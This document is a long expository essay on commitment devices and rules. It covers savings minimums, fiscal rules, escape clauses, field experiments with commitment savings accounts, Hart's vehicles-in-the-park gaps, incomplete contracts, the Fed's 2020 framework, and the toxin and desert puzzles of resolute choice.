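A minimum alone is the best arrangement if and only if the density of θ doesn't fall too steeply as θ rises, in the range where the minimum doesn't bind. A 1% increase in θ may reduce the density by at most (2 − β)/(1 − β) per cent. That limit is 4% when β is two thirds and 11% when it is 0.9, so almost any distribution meets the condition if temptation is mild. Where the condition fails, the best arrangement may include forbidden bands or money burning. Money burning means that the worker can spend more in June only by giving up some of the $1,000 to no one's benefit.

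Amador and colleagues also concluded that a minimum savings rule is always at least part of the solution, and that the people with the greatest need should burn no money. They made a similar claim about cases with only two possible levels of need. In *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”*, Ambrus and Egorov showed that these claims were too strong. The best arrangement can burn money when there are two levels of need, and it can burn money at the highest level even when needs vary continuously. A limit on spending is still part of the solution, but it may come with a penalty that wastes money when the worker needs it most. The condition under which a minimum alone is enough is a separate theorem.

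A worker can enforce the minimum without any contract about needs by putting $471 in an asset that nobody can sell before December. People often use more elaborate rules, such as separate monthly budgets for clothes and restaurants. Galperti shows that these can help when the worker buys several goods and needs vary between them. If the worker overspends on one good in a month when total spending is ordinary, a limit on the total does little, but a cap on that good can still limit the overspending. However, the cap distorts what the worker buys, and this distortion discourages overspending less as the bias grows. Separate budgets are therefore useful when the bias is weak, but a strong bias calls for a savings minimum alone. So someone with many detailed rules may be less tempted than someone with one simple rule.

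### When one year's need predicts the next

Governments face a similar problem with borrowing, since politicians may value immediate spending more when they control the budget than they did when they wrote the rules. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Persistent Shocks* (Halac and Yared, 2014) reports that the number of countries with fiscal rules, mostly limits on deficits or debt, rose from 7 in 1990 to 80 in 2009. If each year's need for spending is independent of the last, the best long-term plan is to set the best limit every year, so a government would have no reason to change next year's limit in advance.

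Needs usually persist, though. A country in recession this year is more likely than others to be in recession next year. Halac and Yared show that the best plan then discourages overspending this year with the threat of rules that are too lax next year. Suppose that a government with low needs is tempted to spend as if its needs were high. Under the plan, any government that spends heavily this year will have too loose a limit next year. Loose limits do the most harm when needs are low, because that is when a biased government overspends the most. A government whose needs are low now expects them to stay low, so the threat deters it more than it deters a government whose needs really are high.

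Under the plan, the government has to carry out the threat against honest spenders too, because nobody can tell them apart from pretenders. By the next year, the loose limit has already had its effect and is now a bad rule. A government that chose its rules afresh each year would replace it with a tighter one and lose the deterrent. This is Kydland and Prescott's time inconsistency applied to choosing rules instead of acts. Committing to have a rule every year isn't enough, because the best sequence of rules also has to be protected from revision.

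The best sequence of limits is also much harder to follow, because each limit depends on the whole history of needs. A government that sets its limit each year needs to know only its current debt and last year's need. Under the best sequence, a year of low need restores discipline, while a run of bad years produces alternating large and small distortions and can eventually push the country to the maximum debt it can carry. Halac and Yared derive this in a model where the government can commit to such a plan forever. Real governments often renegotiate their limits each year, so the simpler yearly rule is more realistic.

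### Overriding a rule at a price

Some fiscal rules contain a formal escape clause that lets a government suspend them temporarily. Others have none, and governments break them anyway, as France and Germany did in 2003. An escape clause can be valuable if emergencies are rare but severe. To show this in the cap model, suppose that the right act is 3 on one occasion in a hundred, and that otherwise t is uniform between 0 and 1 as before, with b at 0.2.

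The cap of 0.8 is now a poor rule. In an emergency its error is 2.2, which gives a loss of 4.84, and the expected loss rises from 0.029 to 0.077, worse than the 0.040 under full discretion. Raising the cap to 3, the best single value, only lowers the expected loss to about 0.040, and a cap that high never binds on ordinary occasions.

Suppose the cap stays at 0.8, but the later self can override it by accepting a penalty of 0.2, in the same units as the loss. On an ordinary occasion, by its own biased standard, the later self could gain at most 0.16 by overriding, so it obeys the cap. In an emergency it gains 5.76, so it accepts the penalty and picks 3.2. The earlier self then loses 0.04 from the bias and 0.2 from the penalty, but only once in a hundred times, and the expected loss falls to 0.031. No one has to check whether an emergency has occurred, because the later self has reason to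 override the cap only when one has.

Susanne Lohmann, a political scientist, designed an escape clause of this kind for monetary policy. She started from Rogoff's inflation-averse central banker, who keeps inflation low but does too little when a shock hits output. In Lohmann's design, the government can dismiss the banker but suffers a loss if it does. In ordinary years the loss outweighs the benefit of dismissal, so the banker can ignore the government's wish for a boom. After an extreme shock, the benefit would outweigh the loss. The banker foresees this and accommodates the shock, so the government can get the flexibility it needs without dismissing anyone.

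Lohmann argues in *Why Do Institutions Matter?* that the penalty for defecting comes from audiences who punish the government, and that a well-designed institution can be both flexible and credible. But people's expectations can make an escape clause create the kind of emergency it was meant for. If investors come to believe that a government will use the clause to abandon a fixed exchange rate, they demand higher interest rates, which makes the fixed rate more expensive to keep and the override more attractive.

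If someone can check the agent's reasons, a commitment can require proof instead of imposing a penalty. In *Commitment vs Flexibility with Costly Verification*, Halac and Yared study an agent who may either choose any action below a threshold or request an inspection and be assigned the action it shows to be right. This arrangement is best if inspections are cheap enough. If they are expensive, it may be better to inspect only medium-sized requests.

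### Experiments with savings accounts

A bank in the Philippines used almost exactly this design in a savings account. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, who describe the account in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, worked with the bank to offer it to 710 randomly chosen clients. A client chose a date or an amount and could not withdraw anything before reaching it. The bank made exceptions only for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area, and it required documents, such as a hospital bill. The account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one and differed only in its restrictions and a few optional aids to saving, such as a locked box.

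Of the 710 clients, 202 (28.4%) opened an account. Women whose survey answers showed more impatience about the present than about the future were more likely to open one, as the theory of present bias predicts, but the relationship was weak for men. After a year, average savings at the bank had risen by 411 pesos (about $8) more among clients assigned to the offer than in a control group, a difference equal to roughly 80% of their starting savings. Nobody used the emergency exceptions in the first six months.

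The average hides many failures. Half the accounts never received another deposit after the opening one, and of the 62 clients who had set a target amount, only 6 reached it within the year. Clients assigned to the offer were more likely to increase their savings than clients in a third group, whom the bank only encouraged to save, but the difference in average savings between these two groups was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. However, 110 of the accounts with a target date reached it during the year, and 109 of those clients chose to leave their money in, which suggests that most of them didn't regret the restriction.

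The account limited withdrawals but didn't require deposits, so it was not quite the minimum savings rule of Amador and colleagues. In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) tested something closer to that rule, also in the Philippines, with 913 people on low incomes. Half could open an account that required fixed deposits every week or two, with a penalty for default that they chose themselves and that went to charity. A quarter could open an account that only restricted withdrawals, and the rest were the control group.

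| | Fixed deposits with a penalty | Restricted withdrawals |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the offer | 27% | 42% |
| Average increase in bank savings across everyone offered the account | 429 pesos | 148 pesos |
| Failed to follow through | 55% defaulted | 79% made no deposit after the first |

Fixed deposits raised average savings almost three times as much. Yet more than half of those who signed up for them defaulted and lost between 150 and 300 pesos, about a day's wage. Bad luck doesn't explain the defaults well, because sudden illness or loss of income would have interrupted savings plans at all stages, but most clients either stopped right after opening the account or completed the plan.

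John's preferred explanation is that people underestimated their own present bias and chose penalties that were too small. Suppose a deposit costs 100 units of utility when it is due and brings 105 later. A saver who believes that β is 0.9 expects to value the later benefit at 94.5 when the deposit is due, and concludes that a penalty of 10 is enough, because defaulting would leave only 90. If β is really two thirds, the saver will value the benefit at only 70, so they will default, pay the penalty and end up worse off than without the account. A saver who knew the true β would insist on a penalty above 30 or refuse the contract. Consistent with this explanation, among people with similar present bias, those who seemed more aware of it were less likely to sign up, but chose higher penalties when they did and defaulted less often.

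A stricter commitment can also put people off, even when it would leave them no worse off if they kept to the plan. Karlan and Linden (2025), in *Loose knots*, compared two savings schemes for children in 136 Ugandan primary schools. Both held the money until the end of term. One then paid it out as a voucher for school supplies or services, and the other paid it in cash at a market where supplies were on sale. Children saved more when they would get cash. In schools that also held a workshop for parents, the cash scheme increased spending on school supplies and raised test scores by 0.10 standard deviations. The voucher scheme brought no such improvement. But Karlan and Linden also cite an American experiment in which the accounts with the harshest penalty for early withdrawal attracted the most money, so the Ugandan result doesn't support looser commitments in general. It is also unclear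 whether the savings in Uganda belonged to the children or their parents, and so whose temptation the scheme restrained.

### Who chooses commitment, and who would gain from it

Economists have often treated demand for a commitment as evidence that people understand their own temptations. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Who Chooses Commitment?* with 1,248 members of an American gym. Members chose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went to the gym at least a set number of times in the next four weeks. The second option can't pay more than the first, so the natural reason to choose it is to motivate oneself. When the target was 8 visits, 64% chose it, compared with 49% for 12 visits and 32% for 16.

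The researchers also offered contracts that paid $80 only if the member went *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Few members probably wanted help staying away, but between 27% and 34% accepted these contracts, and those who accepted a contract to go more often were more likely to accept one to go less often. Carrera and colleagues ruled out simple confusion between the two kinds of contract and concluded that many members had misjudged what the offers were worth. Telling members how often they had gone in the past, and that people at this gym tend to overestimate their visits, made them more aware of their present bias and less willing to sign up to go more often.

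Carrera and colleagues estimated from members' forecasts and actual visits that the average β was 0.55 but that members believed it was 0.84. The contracts increased exercise: a randomly assigned group who would receive the $80 only if they made 12 visits made about 3.5 more visits than they otherwise would have. But the researchers estimated that people who chose the contracts were worse off on average, by $8 to $19 depending on the target. Many missed the target and forfeited the money, and others put off their visits and then crowded them into the last weeks. A small payment for each visit, offered to everybody, would have produced the same increase in exercise more efficiently. These welfare figures depend on the beta-delta model, but the demand for contracts to exercise less doesn't, and it is strong evidence that people don't always choose commitments wisely. Abel Brodeur's 2024 reproduction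 confirmed Carrera and colleagues' main results.

People can also make the opposite mistake and turn down a commitment that would help them. In *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026), DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues studied about 4,500 customers of a pawnshop lender in Mexico City. With an ordinary pawn loan, the borrower can repay at any time within three months. A borrower who fails to repay in full loses any payments already made and the pawned item, which is usually gold jewellery worth more than the loan. On average, borrowers put their chance of recovering the item at 92%, but 44% of the loans ended in default.

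The experiment assigned some borrowers to the ordinary contract and others to three monthly instalments, with a fee of 2% of any late instalment. A third group could choose between the two. Compulsory instalments cut the cost of borrowing by 19% and the default rate by 17.5%, yet only 11% of the borrowers who had a choice picked the instalments.

The third group, which had a choice, differed from the borrowers who had to pay in instalments only in that its refusers had flexible loans. Any difference in results between the two groups therefore reflects how instalments affect people who would refuse them. Instalments saved these people an average of 192 pesos each, and DiTraglia and colleagues found no sign that the people who chose instalments gained more than those who refused. Overconfidence could plausibly explain the refusals, because borrowers who feel sure of repaying see no use for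 a device that prevents default, but the experiment can't establish this.

Lower borrowing costs don't necessarily make borrowers better off, and some may have had good reasons to want flexibility. Impatience alone is unlikely to be one, since only a discount rate of more than 1,000% would justify the ordinary contract. The lender had little reason to correct the mistake. It earned more from a default than from a loan repaid on the last day, and the researchers estimate that instalments reduced its profit per borrower by 12% to 19%. No pawnshop in Mexico City offered instalments outside the experiment.

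## Why standing policies fail in situations nobody foresaw

The earlier self in the cap model could set a sensible penalty for overriding the cap because it knew how rare emergencies were. It was uncertain whether one would occur, but it had thought of the possibility and given it a probability. An agent is unaware of a possibility if it has never thought of it. Such an agent can't plan for the missing case, and checking its probabilities won't reveal the omission, because they already add up to one.

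In theory, a policy has no gaps, because it assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. But nobody can write down or remember a policy that complete, so people write a short list of categories with an act for each. Whoever follows the policy then has to decide which category a new case belongs in. This can go wrong in three ways: the list may have no category for the case, the prescribed act may defeat the policy's purpose, or the follower may put the case in the wrong category.

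### No vehicles in the park

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave a famous example in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958). A rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argued that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases, and that nature and human invention keep adding to the penumbra. Somebody has to decide these cases, and they can't do it by logic alone.

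A rule against vehicles in a park doesn't cover loudspeakers, even though a loudspeaker may disturb the park more than a car would. It is also unclear whether the rule bans roller skates. If people may do whatever the rules don't forbid, the loudspeaker is allowed, although nobody decided that it should be.

A rule can also apply clearly and defeat its own purpose. Hart's critic Lon Fuller imagined a railway station that bans sleeping to stop homeless people from living there. A passenger who nods off while waiting for a late train clearly breaks the rule, but he isn't living in the station. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, prefers this to Fuller's example of a working military truck mounted as a war memorial in a park that bans vehicles. One can argue that a truck on a pedestal is no longer a vehicle. In the real case of *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), a man had murdered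 his grandfather, who had named him in his will. The majority and the dissenting judge agreed that New York's statute, read literally, gave him the inheritance, but the court refused to let him have it.

Hart gives the example of a judge who misclassifies cases under a rule banning vehicles from a park. The judge looks at an ordinary car and defines a vehicle as anything that runs on land, can carry a person and propels itself. This definition fits every case the judge had in mind, but it also requires the judge to ban a child's electric car and admit bicycles, whatever the effect on the park.

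Fuller drew a stronger conclusion from the truck, that nobody can tell whether a rule applies without knowing its purpose. Schauer replies that the example works only because a truck is a vehicle whatever the rule's purpose. A memorial bed of poppies would have raised no puzzle. Schauer's reply matters for precommitment because if a rule covered only the cases where applying it served its purpose, adopting it would bind people to little more than pursuing that purpose as they later saw it.

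More careful wording can narrow the penumbra but can't remove it. Hart gave two reasons in the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* of his later book, *The Concept of Law*. Legislators can't know every combination of facts that will arise, so their aims are also partly unsettled. When they banned cars, they decided that quiet was worth more than the convenience of driving through the park. They never weighed quiet against the pleasure children get from electric toy cars, so a park keeper can't settle that case by asking what they wanted. Hart wrote that fixing a rigid definition beforehand means settling such questions "in advance, but also in the dark". The new case lacks utilities as well as a probability, and whoever discovers it must supply both. Updateless decision theory has the same difficulty.

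### Gaps that are worth leaving

Some gaps are deliberate, because closing them would cost more than it is worth. Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, from standards, such as a ban on "excessive" speed. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats the difference as one of timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, and courts give a standard its content afterwards. Suppose that working out a rule costs S, applying it to one case costs r, and judging one case under a standard costs j. If n cases will arise, and the standard itself costs almost nothing to write, the rule is cheaper when

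S + n × r < n × j, or n > S/(j − r).

If the rule takes 90 hours to work out and an hour to apply, and judging a case afresh takes 10 hours, the rule is worth having once there are more than 10 cases. These hours include the time of the people who have to obey the law. Drivers can check a speed limit more easily than they can guess what speed a court will call excessive, so people are also more likely to follow a rule than a standard.

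Rules also lead to mistakes, since they cover some cases they shouldn't and miss others they should. If these mistakes waste the equivalent of 4 hours more per case than mistakes under the standard, the break-even point rises from 10 cases to 18. If the difference is 9 hours, the rule is never worth having.

The same reasoning applies to a single exception. If an exception takes 20 hours to draft and saves 9 hours each time it is needed, it is worth drafting only if the drafter expects to need it at least three times. A sensible drafter will therefore leave out many rare cases, except those where a mistake would be disastrous. But a drafter can't estimate how often an exception will be needed for a case they have never thought of. Experience can give them at most a rough idea of how often surprises of any kind occur, which may be enough to justify keeping someone available to judge them.

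In *Second-Order Decisions*, Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit (1998) generalise the choice between rules and standards. People make a second-order decision when they choose, in advance, a strategy for avoiding ordinary decisions or making them easier. Adopting a rule takes a lot of thought beforehand and little when a case arises. Delegating takes little thought beforehand and leaves the work to somebody else. Flipping a coin takes hardly any thought at either time.

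Among these strategies, they distinguish a rule with exceptions from a presumption. A restaurant might ban all dogs except guide dogs. That rule would wrongly keep out a police officer's bomb-sniffing dog, because its author had to list the exceptions beforehand. A presumption against dogs allows any exception with a strong enough reason. People can also follow a presumption when they don't know whether an exception applies, until they find a good reason not to. With a rule with exceptions, they can't tell what the rule requires until they know.

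In *Second-Order Decisions*, a later version of the essay, Sunstein (2023) recommends small, reversible steps to people who lack reliable information and have reason to fear unexpected harm. He cites computer experiments by the psychologist Dietrich Dörner, in which participants tried to help the inhabitants of a simulated region with projects such as drilling wells and improving the care of cattle. Most eventually caused a calamity because they missed the side effects of their interventions, while the few who succeeded took small steps and watched what happened. But Sunstein warns that small steps make it hard for other people to plan.

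### When a contract is silent

Contracts are policies that two parties adopt together, and most leave a great deal out. Economists call a contract incomplete if its terms depend less on future circumstances than the parties would like. Oliver Hart and John Moore, building on Hart's work with Sanford Grossman, argued that when a contract doesn't cover a situation, the owner of the asset involved decides what to do with it. On their view, ownership is the right to make every decision about an asset that the contract hasn't already settled.

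This right affects what people do long before any gap appears. Suppose a supplier can spend 30 to develop a part that will be worth 50 to a manufacturer. Neither can describe the part yet, so they can't fix a price now and will instead bargain once it exists, splitting the gain equally. If the manufacturer owns the machine that makes the part, the supplier has nothing to sell elsewhere and gets 25. The supplier foresees this and doesn't invest, although the investment would have created a net gain of 20. If the supplier owns the machine and could earn 40 from another customer, it gets that 40 plus half of the remaining 10, or 45, so it invests. But the manufacturer then has less reason to make its own investments, so ownership should tend to go to the party whose investments matter more.

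Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, objected that this theory assumes people can forecast their payoffs from a trade even when they can't describe what will be traded. The supplier can't describe the part but knows that it will be worth 50 and that bargaining will yield 25. Maskin and Tirole argued that such people can write a contract about payoffs and fill in the physical details later. Under fairly general conditions, if the parties can commit not to renegotiate, they do as well as if they had been able to describe everything at the start.

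The difficulty is getting people to report the payoffs honestly. *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (Maskin, 2002) describes a contract that would do this. When the good is ready, the buyer announces what it is worth and the seller announces what it costs to make. The price rises one for one with the announced value, so the seller receives the full return on any improvement. This tempts the buyer to understate the value. Suppose the good is worth 100 to the buyer, who announces 60. If the seller challenges the announcement, the buyer pays a fine and must choose between buying the good for 80 and not trading. A buyer who valued it at 60 would refuse, but this buyer gains 20 by accepting, which exposes the lie. If the challenge fails, the seller pays twice the fine. The buyer therefore has no reason to lie, and the seller has no reason to challenge an honest buyer. A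 matching procedure keeps the seller honest about costs.

Hart and Moore, and separately Ilya Segal, replied that the parties would renegotiate. The fine for a failed challenge has to go to an outsider, because otherwise the buyer could profit by making a justified challenge fail. But just before paying the outsider, both parties would gain by cancelling the contract and sharing the money. In Hart and Moore's model and in Segal's, renegotiation makes such contracts no better than no contract if there are enough possible states. Maskin answers that people who dislike risk could replace the fine with a gamble that averages zero. The gamble deters the seller without rewarding the buyer on average, so there is no payment to an outsider for the parties to save.

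This answer rescues the theorem but keeps its most demanding assumption, that people can foresee their payoffs. Maskin concedes that this may be too much to expect. A party unaware of what might happen has a much harder problem than one who can forecast a part's value but not describe the part, and may not know even the range of what is at stake. A Japanese text from the publisher Yuhikaku notes that nobody observes mechanisms like Maskin and Tirole's in the real economy. It describes Hart's later work with Moore, in which a contract shapes what each party feels entitled to. A seller who feels cheated by the price may deliberately supply poorer goods, so a fixed price that ignores circumstances can be better than a flexible one that invites grievances. Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, maintains that the theory of complete contracts may still explain institutions such as ownership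 and authority.

### The Federal Reserve's promise of low interest rates

In August 2020 the US Federal Reserve adopted a new policy framework. *Challenges Around the Federal Reserve's Monetary Policy Framework and Its Implementation* (English and Sack, 2024) describes two main changes. Under "flexible average inflation targeting", the Fed would let inflation run moderately above its 2% target for a while after inflation had been below it. The Fed would also respond only when employment fell short of its maximum level, where before it had responded to deviations in either direction. The review behind these changes was unusually thorough. According to the paper, it included public events around the country, a conference, many staff papers and discussion at five consecutive meetings of the committee that sets interest rates.

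The framework was a response to the years after the 2007–2009 financial crisis. Unemployment stayed high in those years and inflation kept falling short of 2%, according to Brookings' *The Federal Reserve's monetary policy framework review* (2024). A central bank whose interest rate is already near zero can't cut it much further, but it can promise to keep it there. People who believe the promise borrow and spend more now. The promise is time-inconsistent, because the central bank would rather raise rates once the economy has recovered, so a list of exceptions would have weakened the promise.

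In September 2020 the Fed made such a promise. Such promises are known as forward guidance. It said it expected to keep rates near zero until employment had reached its maximum level and inflation had reached 2% and was on course to moderately exceed it for some time. It also said it would keep buying bonds until it had made substantial progress towards its goals, and later indicated it would finish winding down the purchases before raising rates.

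These conditions suited another slow recovery with too little inflation. But inflation passed 2% in the spring of 2021 and kept climbing, while unemployment was still about 6%. The inflation condition was soon met, but the guidance still called for rates near zero because the employment condition wasn't. The Fed didn't raise rates until March 2022. By then unemployment had fallen below 4%, and annual core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, had passed 5%, according to Employ America's *In Defense of the 2020 Fed Framework's Emphasis on Full Employment* (2025).

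Every central banker had conceived of high inflation, so this wasn't unawareness in the strict sense. But the designers gave that possibility little weight and wrote the framework's conditions for different circumstances. The guidance still applied but no longer served its purpose, like the ban on sleeping in the station. Officials also seem to have misclassified the inflation as a temporary result of supply problems. Central banks usually wait out that kind of inflation, and waiting is the correct response to it. The delay could therefore have come from the policy, the forecast or both.

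Romer and Romer (2024), in *Did the Federal Reserve's 2020 Policy Framework Limit Its Response to Inflation?*, examined the Fed's documents and speeches. They concluded that the two most explicit changes, average inflation targeting and ignoring employment above its maximum, had little effect. They put more weight on two subtler changes, the move away from acting before inflation appeared and, especially, a stronger emphasis on employment. Eggertsson and Kohn (2023), in *The Inflation Surge of the 2020s*, examined the framework along with the Fed's forward guidance and bond purchases. They argued that the framework had an inflationary bias ill-suited to the 2020s and that, together with the guidance, it contributed to the surge.

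Averaging may have mattered more than Romer and Romer allow. Cardamone, Consolvo and colleagues (2025) estimated how the Fed set interest rates before and after 2020, and found that it switched from reacting to current inflation to reacting to average inflation. This would slow the response to a sudden surge. If inflation is 1.5% for three years and then 5%, the four-year average is only about 2.4%, so a central bank that reacts to the average would respond to a small overshoot even though current inflation is 3 points above a 2% target. But an average lags behind current inflation, so a central bank that was late for any other reason, such as a bad forecast, would also appear to be following the average. It is hard to tell these explanations apart from a single episode of high inflation.

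The economists Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard instead attributed most of the early rise in inflation to energy and food prices and to shortages of particular goods, which no American interest rate could have prevented. The Bank of England, which hadn't adopted the Fed's framework, first raised rates only three months before the Fed did, and British inflation went above 10%. Employ America defends the framework's emphasis on employment against Romer and Romer's criticism. These arguments explain the inflation better than they explain the Fed's delay. The framework and guidance probably account for part of the delay, but the British experience suggests that a central bank could be late without them.

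The Fed revised the framework in August 2025. It kept the 2% target but dropped the wording about shortfalls and the plan to make up for past low inflation. The new statement allows the Fed to act early if a tight labour market threatens price stability. The revised framework fits a wider range of circumstances, but it commits the Fed to less if interest rates get stuck near zero again.

### What each repair gives up

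The people who make a policy can prepare for surprises without knowing what they will be. They can write the purpose into the policy, give it an expiry date, name someone to decide the cases it doesn't cover, or tell its followers to reconsider what to do when something unforeseen happens. Each of these measures also gives a tempted agent a way to abandon the policy, and Barro and Gordon's inflation game can show how much harm that does.

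With the earlier figures, society's loss is 0 under a rule of zero inflation that everyone believes and 8 under discretion, which produces inflation of 4%. Suppose the government may suspend the rule in unforeseen circumstances, but also suspends it without good reason in a fraction m of ordinary years. If the public can't tell which years these will be, it expects inflation of m × 4%. The government then gains from surprise inflation in the years when it cheats and loses from unexpectedly low inflation in the others. These effects cancel on average, so the average loss is just the harm from inflation itself, m × 8. A government that misuses the clause one year in ten loses a tenth of the rule's benefit.

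| Policy | Average loss in ordinary years | Use in an unforeseen case |
|---|---|---|
| Zero inflation without exceptions | 0 | None |
| Purpose clause: "unless public welfare requires otherwise" | 8 | Allows any response |
| Expiry date | 0 before it, 8 afterwards unless renewed | None until the date |
| Named decider who gives inflation four times society's weight | 0.5 | Allows any response, by the decider's priorities |
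| Fresh deliberation, misused one year in ten | 0.8 | Allows any response if someone recognises the case |

The government in this model inflates because it wants what is best for the public, so a clause that lets it depart from the rule for that purpose removes the whole commitment. Naming a narrower purpose preserves more of it. "No vehicles that disturb the peace" would allow the war memorial and still keep out motorcycles, though the owner of a quiet electric car could reasonably argue that the rule allows it too.

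An expiry date keeps a commitment intact until then, but a surprise can come long before it. The Fed planned to review its framework about every five years, and the revision came more than three years after American inflation had peaked. An expiry date also makes a commitment less useful to anyone planning beyond it. For example, a tax pledge that lapses in five years gives little assurance to a firm building a factory to last thirty.

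A policy can name someone to decide cases that nobody has described, and the commitment holds to the extent that the decider doesn't share the temptation it guards against. H. L. A. Hart's example is a legislature that requires an industry to charge a "fair rate" and leaves an expert body to work out what that means. The owner of an asset is a less reliable decider, because the owner profits from the decision. Outsiders also have to be able to predict roughly what the decider will do, or they can't plan for it.

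How well an instruction to deliberate afresh works depends on who may declare a situation unforeseen. Every situation has some feature that the policy's makers never considered, so an agent looking for an excuse will find one. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit's presumption limits this by requiring a reason of a certain kind and weight, and Lohmann's escape clause by penalizing the override. How strict the test must be depends on how other people respond to the exception. In the inflation game, every misuse raises expected inflation. In the territorial dispute, the threat deters attack even if retaliation is far from certain, so the first country could keep a wide exception for unforeseen circumstances.

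## Whether it is rational to carry out a plan that no longer pays

Contracts, penalties, inspections and reputation make a policy unattractive or impossible to abandon. Sometimes an agent has none of these and can only resolve to follow its plan. Suppose also that the plan has already brought its benefit by the time the agent has to act, so that carrying it out would only leave the agent worse off. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* describes a suspicion that commitment is always either redundant, because the option committed to is the best one anyway, or irrational, because it isn't. Philosophers have tested this suspicion mainly on two puzzles.

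### The toxin and the desert

Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, imagines a billionaire who offers someone $1,000,000 for intending, at midnight, to drink a vial of toxin the following afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. If a brain scanner detects the intention at midnight, the money is in the recipient's bank account by ten the next morning. The recipient can keep it without drinking the toxin.

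| | Drinks the toxin | Doesn't drink it |
|---|---|---|
| Intended at midnight to drink | $1,000,000 and a day's illness | $1,000,000 |
| Didn't intend to drink | A day's illness | Nothing |

Anyone who would accept a day's illness for a million dollars wants to be in the top row. But in either row they do better by not drinking, just as two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever the predictor forecast. The contract rules out hypnosis, side bets and hired killers, so the recipient can't arrange a separate reason to drink. They know that they will have no reason to drink tomorrow afternoon and so won't, and someone who expects not to drink doesn't intend to.

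Kavka concludes that intentions are only partly voluntary. Beliefs depend on evidence, so people can't believe something just because believing it would benefit them. In the same way, intentions depend on reasons for acting. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* cites several philosophers who disagree. They hold that people can form an intention because having it would benefit them, and that doing so is sometimes rational. But even someone who formed the intention to drink the toxin would still have to decide the next afternoon whether to drink it.

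The other puzzle comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A traveller's car breaks down at midnight in a desert. The only other driver stops, and the traveller promises to pay a large reward at home in return for a lift. The traveller can't lie convincingly and never does anything they believe will be worse for them. Once home, they would gain nothing by paying, so they know they would break the promise. The driver can tell, and leaves them there. Parfit points out that the traveller can't solve this by deciding to pay, because nobody can decide to do what they know they won't do.

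In later versions, the driver is a predictor who gives the lift only if the forecast is that the traveller will pay. Suppose the lift is worth $1,000,000 to the traveller, the reward is $1,000, and the forecast is right with probability p. A traveller who would pay can expect p × $999,000, and one who wouldn't can expect (1 − p) × $1,000,000. The traveller who would pay does better if p is above about 50.03%, which is only slightly better than chance.

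### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

A naive chooser adopts the plan that looks best now and assumes it will follow through. At the next choice, it again does whatever looks best, which may mean dropping the plan. A sophisticated chooser predicts its later choices, treats them as fixed, and picks the best plan among those it will follow. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan at the outset and carries it out because it is the plan, even when it would choose differently if it were starting afresh.

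| Chooser | In the desert | In town | Result if the driver forecasts correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Sincerely plans to pay | Would keep the money | No lift |
| Sophisticated | Foresees not paying, so can't plan to pay | Would keep the money | No lift |
| Resolute | Plans to pay | Pays | A lift, for $1,000 |

The naive traveller's failure depends on what the driver can detect. A driver who judged only sincerity would give the lift and never receive the reward. Kavka's scanner also detects only the intention, so a naive recipient could collect the million, reconsider in the morning and not drink the toxin. That is the best outcome in the table, but only people who misjudge themselves can reach it this way.

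The sophisticated traveller correctly predicts their own conduct. Sophisticated choice is dynamically consistent, meaning that the agent never departs from a plan it has made, but this requires only that plans and conduct match. A traveller who expects to refuse payment, and would refuse, is consistent and still spends the night in the desert. The government in Kydland and Prescott's model was consistent in the same way and got a worse result than it could have had.

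Unlike Ulysses, the traveller in town does not seem to have lost their judgement. In *Strategic Rationality*, Spohn proposes that an agent should rank its possible future selves, guarding against those with an inferior point of view and seeking those with a superior one. Brainwashing and forgetting lead to an inferior point of view, and learning leads to a superior one. By this standard, the traveller in town looks superior, since they want the same things as before and know more. Yet the traveller in the desert would give up a great deal to control what that better-informed self does.

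### The case for resoluteness

Edward McClennen, the philosopher who developed the theory of resolute choice, called his book on it a brief for "rationality as a positive capacity, not a liability". Greene's *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018) groups him with Gauthier and Meacham, who also want to connect being rational more closely with doing well. Greene compares decision theory to a drug trial in which the researcher must choose what to vary. If the trial varies the act and holds the forecast fixed, refusing to pay comes out $1,000 ahead. If it varies the theory that the agent follows, the forecast changes too, and the theory that recommends paying comes out almost $1 million ahead. The two sides disagree about which trial measures the rationality of an act, and the comparison doesn't settle that.

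David Gauthier proposed in 1986 that a disposition to choose is rational if no other disposition would bring the agent more utility. He held that acts expressing a rational disposition are also rational. Parfit accepts that it can be rational to acquire such a disposition but denies that this makes the acts rational. In his example, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The man swallows a drug that makes him briefly insane. Threats and torture no longer influence him, so the robber's best option is to flee. It was rational to take the drug, but the man acts irrationally when he then begs the robber to shoot the children. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality". On his view, the traveller should become trustworthy if they can, but would still act irrationally in paying.

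Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, concedes that this position is coherent. He objects that it leaves rational people having to work around their own rationality, and he traces the position to a false comparison between action and belief. If someone offers you a bribe to believe a falsehood, you may benefit from acquiring the belief, but it stays false, because truth doesn't depend on benefit. Gauthier denies that acts are subject to any such independent standard. On his view, a way of deliberating is rational if using it best serves the agent's aim, counting the opportunities it opens as well as the acts it selects, and an act is rational if a rational way of deliberating selects it. Parfit's drugged man is a weak counterexample to this version, since he isn't deliberating.

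Gauthier also supposes that the billionaire would accept another proof of intention, in which a person spends the night tied to a couch with a timed device set to pour the toxin down their throat at eight. Most people would think a million dollars worth the bad night and the day's illness. Simply deciding to drink the toxin earns the same million without the bad night, so Gauthier thinks it must be rational too.

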